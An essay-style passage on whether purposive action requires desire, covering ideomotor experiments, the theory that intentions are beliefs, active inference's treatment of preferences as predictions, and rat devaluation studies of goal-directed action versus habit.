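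A fairer test of James is to tell people which key to press and see whether an irrelevant tone helps or hinders them. Sun and colleagues showed participants a ring with a gap on one side and asked them to press the key on that side as quickly as possible while hearing one of the tones the keys had produced earlier. If the tone called up its own key press, people should have been slower when it belonged to the other key. The researchers found no such difference among 54 people, so they repeated the experiment with 186. The average difference was less than a fifth of a millisecond, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. About nine in ten of the first 54 could say which key had made which tone, so they had learned the connection, but it did not affect their speed.

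Sun and colleagues concede that participants may have suppressed the effect of the tones because they were concentrating on the ring. This would be another case of James's blocking, but it is hard to believe here because the suppression would have had to cancel the effect almost exactly in two separate groups.

Ahrens, Liesefeld and colleagues (2026), in *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, used pictures in place of tones. Participants chose freely between two keys, one that produced a picture of a banana and another that produced a picture of a pig. Later, one of these pictures appeared for less than half a second before a signal indicated which key to press. In the first experiment, seeing the picture that belonged to the correct key did not affect participants' speed. In the second, key presses continued to produce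 their pictures during the test, which should have strengthened the association, but participants were 17 milliseconds slower when the picture matched the correct key. Ahrens and colleagues could only speculate about why the matching picture slowed them.

In their third experiment the matching picture did speed up responses, by 13 milliseconds. But during the learning phase a highlighted box had told participants which key to press, so each picture had regularly followed a particular box. Participants may have connected the picture with the box rather than with their own action. These findings suggest that the idea of a result does little to produce an action when the person has no use for it. They do not refute Elsner and Hommel's first experiment, in which the tone was itself the signal to respond and so had people's full attention.

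The evidence that people anticipate results at all is better. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, cites findings that people start an action sooner when its result will match it, for instance when pressing a key on the left will produce an effect on the left. Since the effect comes after the press, it can influence when the press starts only if the person anticipates it. This was one of the six findings that Janczyk and colleagues replicated. But in such experiments the instructions determine which key is correct, so the anticipation helps people carry out an aim they already have.

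### From the outcome to the action and back

The tone experiments raise a further question that better data would not answer. Suppose the theory is entirely right about learning, and Marta has used a drinks machine with one button for coffee and one for soup. Thinking of coffee now readies her finger for the coffee button, and thinking of soup readies it for the soup button. The two associations are equally strong, and nothing in them determines which drink she should get.

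de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, distinguish two kinds of association that could guide her. An outcome-to-response link runs from the thought of coffee to the movement that has produced coffee before. A response-to-outcome link runs from the thought of pressing a button to the thought of what will come out. The first kind captures how an idea can call up a movement. The second captures how someone considers what she could do and then evaluates where each option would lead.

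If Marta had only outcome-to-response links, she would press for whichever drink she thought of. A picture of soup on the machine could make her press for soup, even if she had just had two bowls. With response-to-outcome links, she can think of each button in turn, recall what it delivers, and compare how much she wants each drink. De Wit and Dickinson argue that the first kind of link matters most in priming, where a cue readies a movement, and that the second is particularly important when people choose according to their current needs. Their model combines both and also lets the value of an outcome influence the choice.

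Response-to-outcome links don't determine which drink she chooses either, since knowing what each button delivers is no help to someone who doesn't care what she drinks. But they do allow her preferences to affect the choice. An outcome-to-response link doesn't, because by the time it operates she is already thinking of a particular outcome. Her thirst could still have an influence earlier, by making her think of coffee. Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018), in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, review research on how far outcome-to-response links are sensitive to motivation, and experimenters can examine the same issue in animals by making an outcome worthless to them.

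Hommel now accepts that ideomotor theory needs a means of selection. In *GOALIATH* he proposes that people store actions together with their effects, and that these stored combinations compete until the one whose effects best match a set of *selection criteria* wins. The criteria come from biological drives, acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and temporary instructions such as an experimenter's. Hommel is wary of saying that people represent goals internally, because behaviour that looks like the pursuit of one goal may be a compromise between several criteria. But his criteria play the role of desire, because they determine which results a person pursues among those she knows how to produce.

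An anticipation can also accompany an action without guiding it. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes a driver who brakes automatically and expects the car to slow down. The situation triggers both the braking and the expectation, so the expectation doesn't make him brake, even though the result is useful to him. If the car slows down, this confirms the expectation and strengthens the habit. A true goal comes before the action, because the person first compares the goal with how things are and then looks for an action that would remove the difference. If the brakes failed and the driver started pulling at the handbrake, slowing down would have become his goal.

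### "I am going to take a walk"

A belief might select an action better than a mental image does, because people can picture many incompatible actions but cannot sensibly believe they will do all of them. This is one attraction of the theory that intentions are beliefs, but its main support is the way people express intentions. Anscombe began her book on intention by comparing "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The first is usually a prediction and the second usually expresses an intention, but the grammar is the same. "I am going to fail this exam" could be either, depending on whether the speaker is bad at the subject or plans to hand in a blank page.

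Defenders of the theory turn this observation into an argument:

1. People express an intention to do something by saying that they are going to do it.
2. To say this is to assert something about the future. It may turn out true or false, and others may rely on it or contradict it.
3. A sincere assertion expresses a belief.
4. So to express an intention is to express the belief that one will do the thing.
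5. The simplest explanation is that the intention *is* a belief of this kind.

The philosopher Paul Grice supported the connection with an imaginary conversation. A man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and his friend says that he will enjoy it. The man answers that he may not be there, because he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. The friend can fairly complain that the man should have said so at the start. It seems that people who announce an intention without such a warning let others assume they believe they will carry it out.

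Davidson thought this shows something about conversation, not intention. Someone who announces a plan knows that others may rely on it, so he owes them a warning if he doubts he will succeed. He may have the same doubts about a plan he keeps to himself and still intend to carry it out. The step from 4 to 5 is also weak. "I'm going to the bakery" expresses the belief that there is a bakery, but the speaker's intention is not that belief. An assertion can express a belief that normally goes with an intention even if the belief and the intention are different states.

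The theory's defenders also have to explain how a belief about an action could bring the action about, and they disagree about how. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman begins with a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there. He stops until he remembers. Velleman takes this to show that people want to know what they are doing. Once Marta expects to air the room at noon, doing something else then would make her wrong about what she is doing. Her wish to avoid this gives her an additional motive to open the window, so having the expectation tends to make it come true.

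Kieran Setiya, in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), takes an intention to be a "desire-like" belief, one that itself has the power to motivate, and does not rely on this general wish. *Intending is Believing* (2018), by Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler, identifies an intention with the belief that one will do something, held on the basis of practical reasoning. Marta's belief that it will rain is based on the forecast, which is evidence that it will, but her belief that she will open the window is based on the room being hot, which is a reason to open it.

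Marušić and Schwenkler can use this difference to answer the objection about Strategic Bomber, who expects to kill the children without intending to. He bases his belief that he will destroy the plant on the advantages of destroying it, and his belief that the children will die on what he knows about bombs. Only the first belief rests on reasons for making it true, so only the first is an intention.

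All three views face a worry that Grice raised. At breakfast, before she has decided anything, Marta has no evidence that she will open the window at noon. If she may start believing that she will because opening it would be good, this looks like wishful thinking. Velleman replies that wishful thinking is a mistake because wishing for something doesn't normally make it true. If Marta does what she expects herself to do, her belief will be true once she has it, and she can know this beforehand. This reply works, but only for actions that she can count on herself to perform.

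### Ten copies

Davidson illustrates this limit with a man who is making ten carbon copies at once and has no confidence that the bottom one will be readable. The man is trying to make ten copies without believing that he will succeed. Yet if all ten are readable, Davidson says, he has made them intentionally.

One might reply that he intends only to *try*, and he does believe that he is trying. But a person always tries to do something in particular. This is an attempt at ten copies, and not at five or at a neat signature, because ten copies are his aim. His belief that he is trying doesn't explain how he came to have that aim, since the belief is true only because he already has it.

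Setiya has suggested a weaker requirement, that someone who intends a result need only be more confident of it than he would otherwise have been. Suppose the man thinks that he has a 5% chance of making ten legible copies if he writes normally and a 40% chance if he presses hard. Once he sets out to press hard, his confidence rises to 40%, so he meets the requirement. But pressing hard may also raise the chance of tearing the top sheet from 1% to 30%, so he also becomes more confident that he will tear it, though he isn't trying to. Since his confidence rises for both the aim and the side effect, something else has to distinguish them. In Setiya's theory this is the belief's power to motivate.

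Setiya also points out that the man knows he is writing and pressing hard, which is how he makes the copies. It may well be that nobody acts intentionally without believing that he is doing something, and this would keep a link between intentional action and belief. But it doesn't make the aim a belief, because the man aims to make ten copies without believing that he is making them.

Michael Thompson defends the connection with belief in another way. "He is making ten copies" describes an action in progress, and it can be true even if the first attempt fails, just as a man can be crossing a road although he never reaches the other side. If only eight copies are legible, the man will take fresh paper and start again. He can therefore believe that he is making ten copies without being sure that this stack will produce ten legible ones. This describes ordinary office work well, but it is less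 convincing if the man has only one set of carbon paper. Thompson compares such a man to someone who buys a lottery ticket and, if he wins, does not win intentionally. But having only one chance does not change what the man is aiming at, since he still presses harder than he would for five copies and will be disappointed with nine.

Velleman accepts more of the objection than the others do. He distinguishes being *settled* on doing something from having it as a *goal*, and applies his theory only to the first. The copier's goal is to make ten copies, but he has not settled that there will be ten. This distinction lets Velleman keep the claim that decisions are beliefs, but he can no longer claim that all purposive action depends on such beliefs. Much purposive action is like the copier's. People apply for jobs, look for lost keys and shoot at distant targets without believing that they will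 succeed.

### Bratman's objections

Bratman argues that people can be settled on doing something without believing that they will do it. He gives the example of a man who intends to move a heavy log from his driveway this morning. The man doubts that he is strong enough, so he also plans to have a tree company take it away in the afternoon if he fails. He has reason to look for his gloves because he intends to move the log, and reason to think about the tree company because he doesn't believe that he will succeed. For Bratman, a plan normally still has to be consistent with the planner's beliefs, so the man should not intend to move the log if he is sure he can't.

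His other objection concerns an apparent strength of the belief theory. Suppose Marta intends to open the high window, knows that she can do it only with the pole, and does not intend to fetch the pole. Her planning is at fault. If intentions are beliefs, the fault seems easy to explain, because she has three beliefs that cannot all be true: that she will open the window, that she will open it only if she fetches the pole, and that she won't fetch the pole.

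Bratman answers that Marta's beliefs can be consistent while her planning is still at fault. Suppose she has never decided to fetch the pole but mistakenly thinks that she has. She therefore believes that she will fetch it, and her beliefs don't conflict. But she has still not settled on a means that her end requires. Marušić and Schwenkler could say that her belief about the pole is not an intention, because she bases it on evidence, her supposed decision, and not on reasons for fetching the pole. But then the demand she fails to meet is a demand to have beliefs with a practical basis, and the ordinary requirement that beliefs be consistent doesn't explain it.

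Intentions also seem to have the direction of fit of the shopper's list, not the detective's. If Marta intends to open the window at noon and absent-mindedly shuts the door instead, the mistake is in what she did. Velleman replies that a belief can both represent something as true and make it true. When such a belief turns out false, the failure may be in the action that should have followed from it. This reply is coherent, but it gives the states he calls beliefs much of the function usually attributed to desires.

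### Which belief to have

Suppose Marta has a free afternoon and could either walk by the river or stay at home and read. She would do whichever she believed she was going to do. Before she has either belief, the evidence supports neither, and she can see that each would be true if she had it. A concern for the truth therefore gives her no reason to adopt one belief over the other. The belief theory has the same problem as the outcome-to-response link, because it explains how an anticipation could lead to the action but not why she has this anticipation rather than the other. Active inference treats goals as predictions, so it must similarly explain where those predictions come from.

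Velleman answers that people settle on whatever would make most sense to them, given what they know about their own desires, habits and character. If Marta loves the river and has been indoors all week, going for a walk is the easier action to understand. Her desires matter as facts about her that make one story more intelligible than another. But a man who has smoked after dinner for thirty years may want to stop. Expecting to smoke tonight fits his history much better than expecting not to, so if he decides against it, he doesn't seem to be choosing the more intelligible story. Velleman can count the man's wish to stop as part of what an intelligible story must include, but he then has to explain why one recent wish should outweigh a thirty-year habit. The natural explanation is that the man cares more about stopping than about being easy to understand. In any case, Velleman's mechanism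 depends on a wish to know what one is doing, so he has not explained action without desire.

Marušić and Schwenkler say that practical reasons select the belief. The heat is a reason for Marta to open the window only because she would prefer to be cool. If she were growing orchids in the room, the same heat could be a reason to keep the window shut. Not every reason depends so obviously on a preference. Castelfranchi points out that people adopt some goals from duties and other people's instructions, and he does not count these goals as desires. Someone who visits a dull relative out of duty may feel no wish to go. But in the wider sense of desire, which requires no feeling, her sense of duty is a desire, and so is Setiya's motivating belief. Such a belief would be both foresight and desire, so it would be pointless to ask which came first.

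An ordinary prediction does not become an intention just by causing its own fulfilment. Stampe's tennis player double-faults because she expects to, as James's rule and Velleman's theory both require, but she doesn't intend to lose the point. Velleman excludes her by adding that the expectation must arise from a desire for its fulfilment. Marušić and Schwenkler would exclude her because her belief that she will double-fault rests on the evidence of her nerves, not on a reason for doing it. Either way, she sees nothing in favour of double-faulting and would be glad to be wrong.

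## Goals written as predictions: active inference

If Marta would do whatever she expected to do, something has to settle whether she expects to walk by the river or to stay at home and read. Active inference, a theory of the brain developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats goals as predictions. Living things predict that they will be fed, warm and safe, and they act to make these predictions come true. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe how the theory would explain a hungry rat's behaviour, although they do not accept the explanation. The rat expects not to be hungry later, so it expects to press the lever that delivers food, and so it presses the lever. If this explanation is complete, purposive action needs only foresight.

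### Two ways to remove an error

Active inference belongs to a family of theories known as predictive processing. They treat the brain as a model that constantly predicts the signals arriving from the senses. When a signal differs from the prediction, the difference is a *prediction error*, and the brain can remove it by revising the prediction or by acting on the world to make the prediction come true. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a woman in a park takes an approaching shape for a dog, notices features that don't fit, and realises that it is a fox. In the second, she reaches for a cup. Her brain predicts the sight and feel of grasping it, and her arm moves until those sensations arrive.

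Bradshaw and colleagues trace the second idea to James's ideomotor theory. Active inference goes further than James by replacing motor commands with predictions. The motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the sensations from the muscles and joints, and spinal reflexes contract the muscles until the sensations match it.

Whether the brain revises a prediction or moves the body depends on *precision*, the confidence it gives to a prediction or a signal. The brain moves the body when the prediction has more precision than the sensory evidence, and revises the prediction when it has less.

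An agent that only wanted to avoid prediction errors could shut itself in a dark room, predict darkness, and never be wrong. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that this "dark room problem" is serious, and that the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation.

Defenders of the theory have given two kinds of answer, and Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, think most of the literature conflates them. The older answer is that agents have optimistic predictions that they hardly ever revise, such as a full stomach and a body temperature of about 37 degrees. Someone in a dark room gets hungry, and she can remove the resulting prediction error only by leaving to find food. The newer answer, which dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and others, gives agents a way to plan, which the older one does not.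 Agents work out what each course of action would lead to and compare the results with the outcomes they prefer.

### Preferences as probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a machine to act, the machine tries to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Active inference replaces the reward with a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over the observations the agent might make. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, give the rule for turning one into the other. If u(o) is the utility of an observation *o*, its prior preference is

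p(o) = exp(u(o)) / Σ exp(u(o′))

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose Marta is back at the drinks machine, and her utility is 1.39 for coffee and 0 for soup. Since exp(1.39) is about 4 and exp(0) is 1, her prior preference is 0.8 for coffee and 0.2 for soup. Adding the same amount to both utilities would not change these preferences, because they depend only on the difference between the utilities.

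In active inference, the 0.8 is an expectation. Before Marta knows anything about this machine, she expects to get coffee four times in five. The *surprise* of an observation o is −ln p(o), which is 0.22 for coffee and 1.61 for soup, and she acts to avoid surprise.

To choose between courses of action, which the theory calls *policies*, the agent predicts how likely each observation would be if it followed the policy π. Call this prediction q(o|π). The agent then gives each policy a score, its *expected free energy*:

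G(π) = Σ q(o|π) × ln[q(o|π) / p(o)] + Σ q(s|π) × H(s)

The first sum, the *risk*, measures how far the agent's predicted distribution of outcomes diverges from its preferred one, and it is zero when the two match. The second sum is the *ambiguity*. Here *s* is a hidden state of the world, which the agent cannot observe directly, and H(s) is the entropy of the observations in that state, or how uncertain they would be even if the agent knew the state. A road sign in fog is ambiguous in this sense because the same sign may look like a 3 or an 8.

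The agent favours the policy with the lowest score. In most models it chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(−G/β). The lower the "temperature" β, the more reliably the agent picks the best policy.

Expected free energy also gives the agent a reason to explore. If all observations are equally preferred, the policy with the lowest score is the one from which the agent will learn most about the hidden state of the world. Sajid and colleagues tested this in a small computer game about crossing a frozen lake, with the reward removed. The active inference agent still explored to improve its model of the lake, as did a Bayesian reinforcement learner, while a simpler learning program did not seek information. This suggests another reason for an agent to leave the dark room. The room looks the same whatever is in it, so an agent that stays there learns nothing.

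### Coffee for certain, or four times in five

Although the prior preference comes from a utility, an agent that tries to match it may choose differently from one that tries to maximise the utility. Suppose button A on the machine always gives coffee. Button B gives coffee with probability 0.8 and soup with probability 0.2, depending on which canister is behind the panel. Marta can't see the canister, but she will be able to identify it from the drink, so neither button involves any ambiguity.

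A maximiser compares the expected value of ln p(o), which is the utility apart from a constant. An active inference agent compares the risk.

| | Expected log preference (higher is better) | Risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **Button A** | 1 × ln 0.8 = −0.22 | 1 × ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 |
| **Button B** | 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 |

The maximiser presses A and the matcher favours B. At a temperature of 1, the matcher would press B with a probability of about 0.56.

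They give different answers because risk equals the negative of the expected log preference, minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Button A has an entropy of zero, since it has only one possible outcome. Button B has an entropy of 0.50, which exactly cancels its worse expected value. Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* that an agent that optimises expected value alone puts all its probability on the single best outcome. Adding an entropy term spreads the probability over the other outcomes, in proportion to the exponential of their utilities. As Sajid and colleagues put it, a maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, whereas a matcher tries to visit states in proportion to its preferences. They add that some reinforcement learning programs also match distributions, so this contrast does not separate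 active inference from reinforcement learning.

The matcher accepts a chance of soup only when tasting it would give information about the machine, and it does so even if it will never use the machine again. A small change to the machine shows that it doesn't simply like variety. Suppose B always pours the same blend, and Marta knows this, but the blend tastes of coffee four times in five and of soup the rest of the time. The risk is still zero, but the ambiguity is now 0.50, because Marta can know what is in the cup without knowing how it will taste. B's score rises to 0.50 while A's stays at 0.22, so the matcher prefers A.

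A stronger preference also removes the disagreement. With a prior preference of 0.99 for coffee, the risk is 0.01 for A and 0.43 for B, so the matcher presses A as well. A designer who wants an active inference agent to behave like a maximiser can therefore usually get close by giving it strong preferences.

Which button Marta should press can depend on whether her preference is treated as a prediction. If 0.8 only measures how much she likes coffee, she has no reason to turn down guaranteed coffee. But if 0.8 is how often she expects to have coffee, always getting it would differ slightly from what she expects. Most people who prefer coffee would press A, which suggests that they do not treat their preferences as forecasts to be matched.

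### Why not revise the prediction?

*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) summarises Klein's best-known objection, which concerns a starving creature. The creature predicts that it eats when it is hungry. It is hungry and not eating, so it has a prediction error. It could make the effort to find food, or it could drop the prediction. Dropping the prediction would eventually kill it but would remove the error at once, and according to the theory, removing errors is all it is trying to do.

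The philosopher Andy Clark replies in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that desires are webs of prior beliefs, and that one construct can serve as both belief and desire. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, he thinks that predictions which keep an animal alive are so deeply ingrained that the brain gives them very high precision, so evidence of hunger can't dislodge them and the animal has to eat. People also want many things that have nothing to do with survival. Clark explains these wants by shifts in precision, which make different predictions ready to drive action as circumstances change.

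This explains why the starving creature doesn't give up its prediction, but Junker and colleagues describe a later argument of Klein's that this answer creates a problem. A prediction that drives action has to resist evidence, yet people also learn to want different things. A woman who predicts that she drinks tap water when she is thirsty should stop predicting it once she learns that the water is contaminated. But if ordinary evidence could change the prediction, a long walk without water would also weaken it, since she would be thirsty for hours and not drinking. She could add an exception for contaminated water, but she would also need exceptions for salty water, water that belongs to somebody else, and so on without end. If she has separate desires, she can stop wanting tap water without changing her other beliefs.

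Junker and colleagues also object to relying on shifts in precision. Such an account has to explain why the precision of one prediction rises just when acting on it would be useful. If the explanation is that the agent raises it as it sees fit, there is a second agent inside the first, with desires of its own. Clark says that his account is no worse off here than theories that represent utility separately. He has a point, since those theories also have to explain why a person wants one thing in the morning and another in the evening. But they can describe this as a change in her desires without a change in her beliefs, and a theory with a single construct has no simple way to draw that distinction.

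Klein's argument builds on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, whom Junker and colleagues quote as saying that "any values can go with any credences." Lewis also proved a theorem against treating desire as belief, but it applies to a different view, on which wanting something is believing that it would be good. Suppose Marta's desire to walk by the river always equals her confidence that walking would be good. In the decision theory Lewis used, assuming that she will walk does not change how desirable walking is, so it should not change her confidence that walking is good either. That she will walk and that walking is good must therefore be independent propositions, whatever she learns. But suppose she gives each a probability of 0.5, and then learns only that at least one is true. Her confidence that walking is good rises to 0.67, while her confidence that it is good if she walks remains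 0.5. The propositions are no longer independent, so the view cannot hold for an agent who learns from evidence in the ordinary way. Lewis's proof doesn't refute active inference, which identifies Marta's desire with an expectation that she *will* walk, not with a belief that walking is good.

### Where the hand is and where it should be

Yon and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies even to simple movements. Suppose someone's hand is by her side and she wants it to be on a mug. According to active inference, her brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug, and reflexes then move it there. But a single state cannot represent both that her hand is by her side and that it should be on the mug. The theory's answer is that her brain gives less weight to sensory evidence while she moves, so evidence that her hand is still by her side doesn't correct the prediction.

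Precision is relative, so when the brain gives more weight to a prediction, it gives less to the evidence. A prediction that is working as a desire therefore cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people do monitor their movements as they make them. If something disturbs a person's arm while she is reaching for a target, she corrects its path. To do that, she needs to know where her hand is just when, according to the theory, she is ignoring that information. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but they argue that this can't be true of all levels. They also cite addiction, in which people may feel driven to take a drug they do not expect to enjoy.

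Speech raises the same problem, and experimenters can precisely control what a speaker hears. A speaker says "head" into a microphone, and within a twentieth of a second she hears her own voice through headphones, altered so that the word sounds more like "had". Speakers respond by adjusting how they pronounce the vowel. To make the right adjustment, a speaker has to compare the word she hears with the word she meant to say.

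Bradshaw and colleagues compare active inference with two established models of speech control. One compares the sound the speaker hears back with a target sound, which is set by the word the speaker wants to say. The other compares a desired position of the tongue, lips and jaw with an estimate of their current position. Unlike active inference, both models therefore have a separate place for the desired utterance. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that the objection casts doubt on whether a single prediction is enough.

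They also report an answer from *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022), in which the brain makes two comparisons at different levels. At the lower level, it compares the state it expected with the state it is in, which allows it to perceive what the body is doing. At the higher level, it compares the outcome it expects from an action with the outcome it prefers, and this difference drives the intention to act. The speaker can then hear that she said "had" without giving up "head" as her goal.

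The answer works, but only by giving up the claim Yon and colleagues were attacking. Once the model contains an expected outcome and a preferred one, it no longer uses a single state for both. Smith and colleagues seem content with this. They say that active inference models of motor control need not contain desires but that models of decision-making do, and they identify mathematical terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. Yon and colleagues had suggested that models that extend further into the future might restore the distinction. They would welcome this, though they thought it would mean admitting that reducing everything to prediction error had only partly succeeded.

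### What makes an error matter

Smith and colleagues measure the strength of a desire by the size of the error between a person's present situation and the future he prefers. The error is large for a man who longs for ice cream, small for one who would quite like some, and zero for one who doesn't care. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why the size of an error should make anyone act, since it seems possible to register a large error and not act. They ask Clark the same question about predictions with high precision.

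Their own answer is that bodily feeling makes the difference. Some predictions have priority in the brain because the agent's life depends on them. A person's core temperature, for example, has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 degrees, so any departure gets high precision at once, and she feels it as urgent discomfort. Kiverstein and colleagues extend this priority to habits and skills, such as having coffee every morning, because people also try to maintain their way of life. Feelings also help adjust precision from moment to moment. When a plan is reducing errors well, the person feels good and relies on it more, and when it is going badly she feels worse and falls back on old habits.

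This is a believable account of how people come to act on some predictions and not others. It would be much less believable without the extension to habits, since some people climb dangerous mountains for the thrill of it. But it doesn't show that prediction can explain action without desire. Kiverstein and colleagues borrow a definition of affect as a "lack of indifference", and a creature that is not indifferent to what happens to it already cares how things turn out. On their view, ice cream would not count as strongly preferred unless eating it affected the person in some way. So they explain why errors matter by adding something very close to what the critics said was missing.

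In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) starts from the opposite question of why agents ever hold back. A bacterium's receptors act directly on the motor that moves it, so it responds to changes in its surroundings automatically, without needing desire. A honeybee, by contrast, can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to find the food. In Krupnik's view, desire belongs to creatures that can delay action in this way. Krupnik explains inaction by an agent's ability to consider the consequences of its actions, whereas James explained it by a competing idea.

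Krupnik describes desire as a series of inferences. At the top is what he calls *raw desire*, a preference for continuing to exist as the particular agent one is, together with an estimate of how well things are going emotionally. Further down, this shapes the agent's confidence in particular plans. He thinks the series explains why two equally hungry people offered the same food may choose different things. He concludes that we don't need to divide the mind into beliefs and desires.

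The account is weakest at the top of the series. A woman with a terminal illness may be sure that she will not be alive next year and still want very much to live. If raw desire were an ordinary expectation, her doctor's evidence should have removed it. Krupnik can reply that this expectation does not respond to evidence, but desires behave that way, and he himself calls it a preference.

### Removed or relabelled?

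The version of active inference that can plan keeps desire under a new label. Its formula for risk measures the divergence between q(o|π), which represents what the agent foresees if it follows policy π, and p(o), which represents what it prefers. If the agent's preferences were its predictions, the two distributions would always match, every policy would have zero risk, and the agent could never prefer coffee to soup. Expected utility has the same two ingredients, a probability and a value.

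Junker and colleagues reach this conclusion from the way programmers build the models. Table A holds the agent's beliefs about what it will observe in each state of the world, table B holds its beliefs about how its actions change those states, and a separate table, C, holds its preferred outcomes. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red and explores a world in which everything is blue. Table A changes as the agent learns to expect blue everywhere, but table C stays the same, so the agent still wants to see red. This is the difference in direction of fit that separates beliefs from desires, whatever the programmer calls the tables.

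Some defenders of active inference deny this. Friston and two co-authors argued in a 2022 textbook that to prefer a course of action is just to believe that one will take it. But in this literature any probability distribution counts as a "belief", so calling a state a belief doesn't mean that it responds to evidence as beliefs normally do. Whether it does depends on how the probabilities change when the agent learns something.

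Sajid and others later simulated agents whose preferences change like beliefs, so that they came to prefer whatever they observed most often. Agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he is the sort of person who likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life. An ordinary visitor can decide after one bite that he hates it. Desire in these agents is reduced to expectation, so they cannot want something better than they are used to, which shows why most models keep preferences separate from beliefs.

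Engineers who use active inference also have to supply the agent's goals. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that when researchers run such agents in environments designed for reinforcement learning, they commonly treat the reward as an observation that the agent prefers. Torresan and colleagues found that researchers had given hardly any attention to how to specify preferences, so they compared four ways of doing it in a simple navigation task. Agents with intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed best overall but learned less about how their environment worked. All the agents faced the same task, so the differences in what they did and learned depended on preferences that the task alone did not determine.

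Friston has also defended a broader claim that would remove desire from every version of the theory. According to his free energy principle, anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to predict its surroundings and reduce its errors about them. He thinks this leaves a "desert landscape" without goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues reply that the principle may only be a way of describing such things. If the same description fits a person and a drop of oil, we can't learn from it what is going on inside either, and the person may still have desires.

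The case for removing desire is stronger for single movements. Once Marta has decided to press the coffee button, a prediction of how her arm will feel may be all her spinal cord needs to move it. But her brain still has to keep track of where her finger is, and no prediction about her arm explains why she wanted coffee.

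## Testing whether an animal acts on both

An engineer can inspect an active inference model's preferences and beliefs, which are stored in separate tables. An experimenter can't do this with a rat, but can change how much the rat values a food without changing how the rat gets it, or change what the rat's action causes without changing how much the rat values the food. If the rat presses a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing produces it, either change should affect how much it presses.

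In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend their 1990 proposal that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it results from a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. An action meets the *belief criterion* if it depends on the animal's knowledge of what the action causes, and the *desire criterion* if it depends on how much the animal currently wants the result. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses nearly the same criteria to define *goal-directed* action, now the usual term in animal psychology.

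### Making a food worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic test of the desire criterion in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. Then, with the lever out of reach, they repeatedly let the rats eat one of the foods and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Some rats came to reject the food they had earned by pressing, and others came to reject the other food. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to reject the earned food pressed less than the others.

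The last stage has to take place without food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could stop because it learned on the spot that pressing now led to something disgusting. To stop without pellets, it has to combine two things it learned at different times, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that pressed only because the sight of the lever triggered pressing would carry on, since it fell ill with no lever present.

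Devaluation therefore tests more than desire. A rat that did not connect the lever with the food it earned could not have applied its new dislike of that food to the lever.

Experimenters can also lower a food's value by letting the animal fill up on it. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes rats that learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After eating as much as they liked of one food, the rats chose between the lever and the chain, neither of which now produced anything. They clearly preferred the action that had earned the other food. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions, so it cannot explain the preference.

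### Practice and habit

Long training can remove the effect. Adams found that rats reduced their pressing for a devalued food after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. Psychologists call pressing that persists in this way a *habit*. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) summarises the usual explanation, which is that the lever and its surroundings come to trigger the press directly. The rat has the habit because pressing used to bring it food, but a desire for food no longer makes it press.

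Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's pressing becomes a habit because the rat stops experiencing how the food varies with its pressing, not because of repetition as such. A beginner's rate of pressing varies, and the amount of food varies with it, but a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate. Brief training also favours habits if the amount of food depends only weakly on the rate of pressing, as when a pellet becomes available about once a minute however fast the rat presses. If Dickinson is right, the well-trained rat fails a test of desire because its knowledge has changed.

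The effect of long training is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had just been drinking it, although individual rats varied in how their sensitivity changed over time.

The evidence from people is weaker still. In one influential study, people pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos, either in a single session or in six sessions over three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Only those with the longer training kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to repeat this result. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found no effect of practice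 on sensitivity to an outcome's value, and suggests that habits may take weeks or months to strengthen measurably.

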